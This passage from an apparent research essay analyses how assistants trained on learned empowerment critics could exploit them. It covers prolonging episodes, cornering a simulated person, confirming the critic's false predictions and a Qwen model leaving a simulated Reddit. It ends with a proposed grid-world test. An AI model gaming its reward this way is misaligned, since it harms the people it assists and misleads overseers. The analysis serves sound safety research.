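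Something like the keypad has already appeared in measurements of language models. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) used a contrastive critic to score models that operate software tools. In a simulated retail service where the models solved only 3–7% of tasks, the smaller models scored higher than a larger one because they invented a variety of invalid commands, which produced varied error messages. In another test, a Qwen model left a simulated copy of Reddit for outside websites in 40% of its runs, which raised its score even though it failed its tasks. These models were not exploiting the score, since nobody had trained them on it, but the results show where a policy trained on it could find reward without becoming more useful.

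One remedy is to restrict the variables the critic uses. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin et al., 2026) trained agents to maximise their own empowerment in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. The critic used only the agent's inventory. If it had included health, the agent could have earned reward for a skill that lowered its own health. For an assistant, choosing the variables means deciding which effects a person cares about, which is close to the goal inference that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

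### Rewards that favour long episodes

Exact mutual information is never negative, so an assistant that receives it as a reward at every step has the same incentive to prolong an episode as an imitator whose reward is always positive. Suppose the person has a steady 1 bit of empowerment and the discount factor is 0.99. The assistant's total discounted reward is 9.6 bits if it lets the person finish a task in ten steps, and 100 bits if it keeps the person occupied forever. The copilot that hovered instead of landing may have had this incentive too, since its variance bonus was never negative.

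Sometimes the incentive is desirable. Death ends an agent's control over the world, and Ji, Lin and colleagues' agents learned to avoid and kill enemies in Crafter. An agent that received a reward of 1 for every step alive also learned to survive, but it did not learn the more complex crafting. The empowerment estimate therefore contributed more than a positive reward for staying alive.

An assistant's training program usually stops the reward when a person finishes and leaves, just as it does when a person dies. Learning a reward for what comes after the episode ends fixed a similar problem in adversarial imitation, but it would help an assistant only if that reward estimated the control the person still has after leaving.

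A contrastive critic's estimates can be off by a constant. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* states that this constant does not change which policy is best, which is true if every episode has the same length. But if the assistant can end an episode early, a constant of −0.8 nats a step would turn a true value of 0.5 into −0.3, and the assistant would gain by ending the episode. A positive constant would give it an extra reason to continue.

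The error may also differ between states. In Song and colleagues' estimator, the corresponding terms depend on the observation and action, and they may not cancel after limited training. Their critic gave failed website logins an average of −0.094 bits, although the exact quantity cannot be negative. The assistant's critic in the 2024 study has some protection because it learns to match actions to futures and futures to actions. With perfect training, the remaining error is the same constant in every state. An assistant that learns before the critic is fully trained could still seek out states where the error is high.

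### A frozen critic and a cornered person

The variational lower bound holds for any decoder, even a frozen one. If the data come from current behaviour and the program knows the true action probabilities, a decoder that handles unfamiliar states badly will pay too little there on average. But a program that assists a person has to estimate those action probabilities. Let π be the person's true behaviour, π̂ the program's model of it, p the true probability of an action given its result, and q the decoder's estimate. The average reward is then

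I − KL(p‖q) + KL(π‖π̂)

The last term raises the reward when the model of the person is wrong. Suppose π̂ gives eight actions equal probability, which was accurate when the critic was trained. The assistant then traps the person in a corner, where they always stand still. If the decoder recognises standing still with certainty, the reward is log₂(1/(1/8)), or 3 bits a step. The person's actions now carry no information, yet the assistant gets the same reward as if the person were choosing freely among eight actions with different results.

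This exploit is an estimator fault, because updating the model of the person would remove it. If the critic is frozen, nothing corrects its error in situations its data never covered, so the assistant can keep collecting the reward for the rest of training. Frozen success classifiers in robotics had the same kind of weakness.

### Why retraining corrects less than it does in imitation

In adversarial imitation, training the discriminator on an exploit lowers the reward for it, whereas an empowerment critic and its policy both gain when actions become easier to decode. Ji, Lin and colleagues prove what this implies for an agent that alternates between improving its skills and refitting its classifier. Write L(π,q) for the average reward of policy π under classifier q. Then

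I_new = L(π_new, q_new) ≥ L(π_new, q_old) ≥ L(π_old, q_old) = I_old

The first inequality holds because refitting the classifier tightens the bound, which can only raise the average reward. In imitation, the corresponding step penalises exploits. The second inequality holds because the policy improves against a fixed reward. The proof assumes a perfect fit in every round, which neural networks do not achieve in practice.

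Like a skill learner, an assistant could act so that its critic's false prediction becomes true. Suppose a person scratches the left or right ear equally often, and a lamp switches on and off at random, but the critic has wrongly learned that the lamp is usually on after a left scratch. An assistant that can see the gesture gets more reward if it switches the lamp on after left scratches and off after right ones. The new data then confirm the critic's prediction, and the reward rises to a full bit. The critic is now accurate because the person does control the lamp by scratching.

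Retraining removes false estimates that the assistant cannot make true. If a critic overrates an empty room where nothing the person does has a lasting effect, training on data from that room will lower the estimate. Retraining should also correct the model of the cornered person. It does not remove exploits in which the assistant creates real but useless control, and these may become more stable as the critic improves.

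Ji, Lin and colleagues kept retraining their classifier and still saw high estimates without useful behaviour. In one version, the classifier had to account for the exact state where each skill began. On Ant, where empowerment covered 42 variables, the classifier and the skills came to rely on small perturbations. Mutual information was high, but the policy meant to seek empowerment hardly moved.

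In another version, a more flexible classifier gave higher empowerment estimates on Ant than the standard one, but the robot explored less and its skills moved it a shorter distance. When empowerment depended on a ball's position, agents with the flexible classifier moved the ball through 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for the standard version. The researchers caution that estimates from different classifiers are not directly comparable. They also did not calculate the exact empowerment, so the skills may have carried real information in tiny movements, or the classifier may have overestimated how much they carried.

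### What the lower bound does not cover

A program cannot put the person through thousands of trials in every state, so it trains a value network to predict empowerment from the state alone. As with Mohamed and Rezende's state-value network, the prediction is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on true empowerment, and in a new state it is an extrapolation.

A policy that maximises a critic's estimates also selects for positive errors in them. Suppose the critic's errors in 1,000 unfamiliar states are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of half a bit. The largest error will be about 1.6 bits on average, whereas a real choice between two doors provides at most one bit. Errors in neighbouring states are usually related, so this figure is only illustrative, but searching more states generally makes the problem worse.

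Ji, Lin and colleagues designed their training to reduce this risk. In the robot experiments, one policy first moves the agent for 100 steps towards states with high estimated empowerment. A second policy then carries out a random skill for 300 steps from there, so the value network receives data from the states that the first policy moves towards. When the researchers trained the two policies separately from the usual starting state, the first one no longer reliably reached the centre of the arena or a set of blocks, but the average empowerment estimate still rose during training. This could be because the network overrated some region, or because the skills never learned to work away from the starting state.

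The same study reimplemented two older critics. The 2015 critic of Mohamed and Rezende produced very large values early in training, and agents trained with it barely moved on the two Ant tasks. Agents trained with the linear method of Zhao, Lu and colleagues sometimes kicked the ball into a corner of the arena, where empowerment over the ball should be low. This is the closest the published experiments come to an exploit of a learned empowerment critic, but confirming it would require showing that the critic overestimated empowerment in the corner.

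### Limits of the analogy

Effective empowerment, the quantity in the 2024 assistance study, depends on what the person actually does, so an assistant gets no reward for a keypad that nobody touches. But even occasional use can produce a reward. If the person presses a random key on one step in ten and otherwise does nothing, the actions carry up to 1.27 bits per step, provided each pattern stays lit until the state that the critic scores. An even choice between two doors carries 1 bit, and the person may face it only once in an episode.

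Using actual behaviour could also reward an assistant for keeping a person undecided, since predictable actions add nothing to the score. The original definition of empowerment avoids this problem because it considers what the person could do, but it counts the untouched keypad in full. Neither version measures only the choices that matter to the person.

Ding's small network learned to give a balanced mix of answers that had nothing to do with the task. That is a closer parallel to exploiting an empowerment critic than the behaviour of the language models that gave one answer to every question. If all of a person's actions led to the same result, the person would have no empowerment, so an exact measure of empowerment would penalise that kind of collapse.

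Several repairs have also worked. Ji, Lin and colleagues added noise to the classifier's input, used a simpler classifier and limited the variables it received. With the right combinations of these changes, their agents walked to the centre of the arena, approached the ball and gathered materials in Crafter. They unlocked seven or eight of that game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without task rewards. Early in training, some built shelters from plants and crafting tables.

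These successes are weaker evidence about the critic than they appear, because good behaviour can come from a reward that no longer measures the quantity it was meant to measure. In Crafter, an agent unlocked more than nine achievements even though its reward left out the term needed to estimate empowerment. The repairs also deal with small differences and overfitting, whereas a keypad's patterns can be large and easy to see. Adding enough noise to hide these patterns could also hide many useful effects.

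Nearly all the evidence comes from games and simulators. The simulated people in the study by Yang and colleagues follow fixed policies, so they do not adapt to the assistant, whereas a real person might lose interest in a keypad, put it away or switch off the assistant that kept offering it. The studies with real participants did not train an assistant against a learned empowerment critic. The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues built uses an approximate upper bound, so the argument about lower bounds does not apply to it.

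### A test in a world small enough to calculate

Song and colleagues have done part of the necessary experiment. They compared their critic with directly calculated effective empowerment in small grids and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between rods. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists order the same items, was between 0.80 and 0.94. They also calculated the maximum possible empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. But the agents in these comparisons were fixed, so none of them learned from the critic's score.

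A high correlation does not rule out an exploit. The disk puzzle has 81 arrangements. If a critic put the worst one first and ranked the other 80 in the correct order, its rank correlation would still be 0.93. Random sampling would rarely reveal the error, but a policy trained on the critic's score could spend most of its time in that one state.

The missing step is to train an assistant on the critic and recalculate the exact value during training. Yang and colleagues' grid worlds would be a good starting point because researchers can set their size and the number of boxes and walls. A 5-by-5 grid with one person, one assistant and one box has 13,800 arrangements. Adding a keypad with 16 patterns and a screen with four random images brings the total to 883,200, which a computer can still list. The box could block either of two doorways, and an exit could end the episode in some runs.

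The simulated person would pursue changing goals and sometimes press keys. At regular intervals, the researchers would pause training and record three quantities over the states the assistant currently brings about:

- the critic's estimate of the person's empowerment;
- the exact value of the same quantity, with the same horizon and the assistant's current policy;
- the share of randomly chosen places that the person reaches in time.

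The researchers have to recalculate the exact value each time, because the assistant's behaviour affects what the person's actions lead to. They should also check the critic on a fixed set of states, so that they do not mistake a drifting constant for an exploit. They could then use the three quantities to distinguish the main possibilities.

| Critic's estimate | Exact value | Places reached | Likely explanation |
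|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The assistant gives the person useful control |
| Rises | Level or falls | Level or falls | The assistant exploits an estimator fault |
| Rises | Rises | Level or falls | The assistant exploits an objective fault |

The experiment needs at least three kinds of assistant: one with a frozen critic, one with a critic that keeps learning, and one that receives the exact value as its reward. If the argument above is right, the gap between estimated and exact empowerment should grow most with the frozen critic. The assistant with the exact reward should ignore the random screen but still favour the keypad when the person uses it often enough. Varying how often the person presses the keys would show how much use is enough. Comparing fixed-length episodes with ones that end at the exit would show whether the assistant has an incentive to delay the person.

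Some results would count against the argument. If the frozen critic stayed close to the exact value throughout long training runs in several worlds and with several random starts, estimator faults would be less of a concern than the robotics cases suggest. If the assistant with the exact reward opened the doors even for a person who often used the keypad, the objective fault would matter less in practice than the arithmetic implies.
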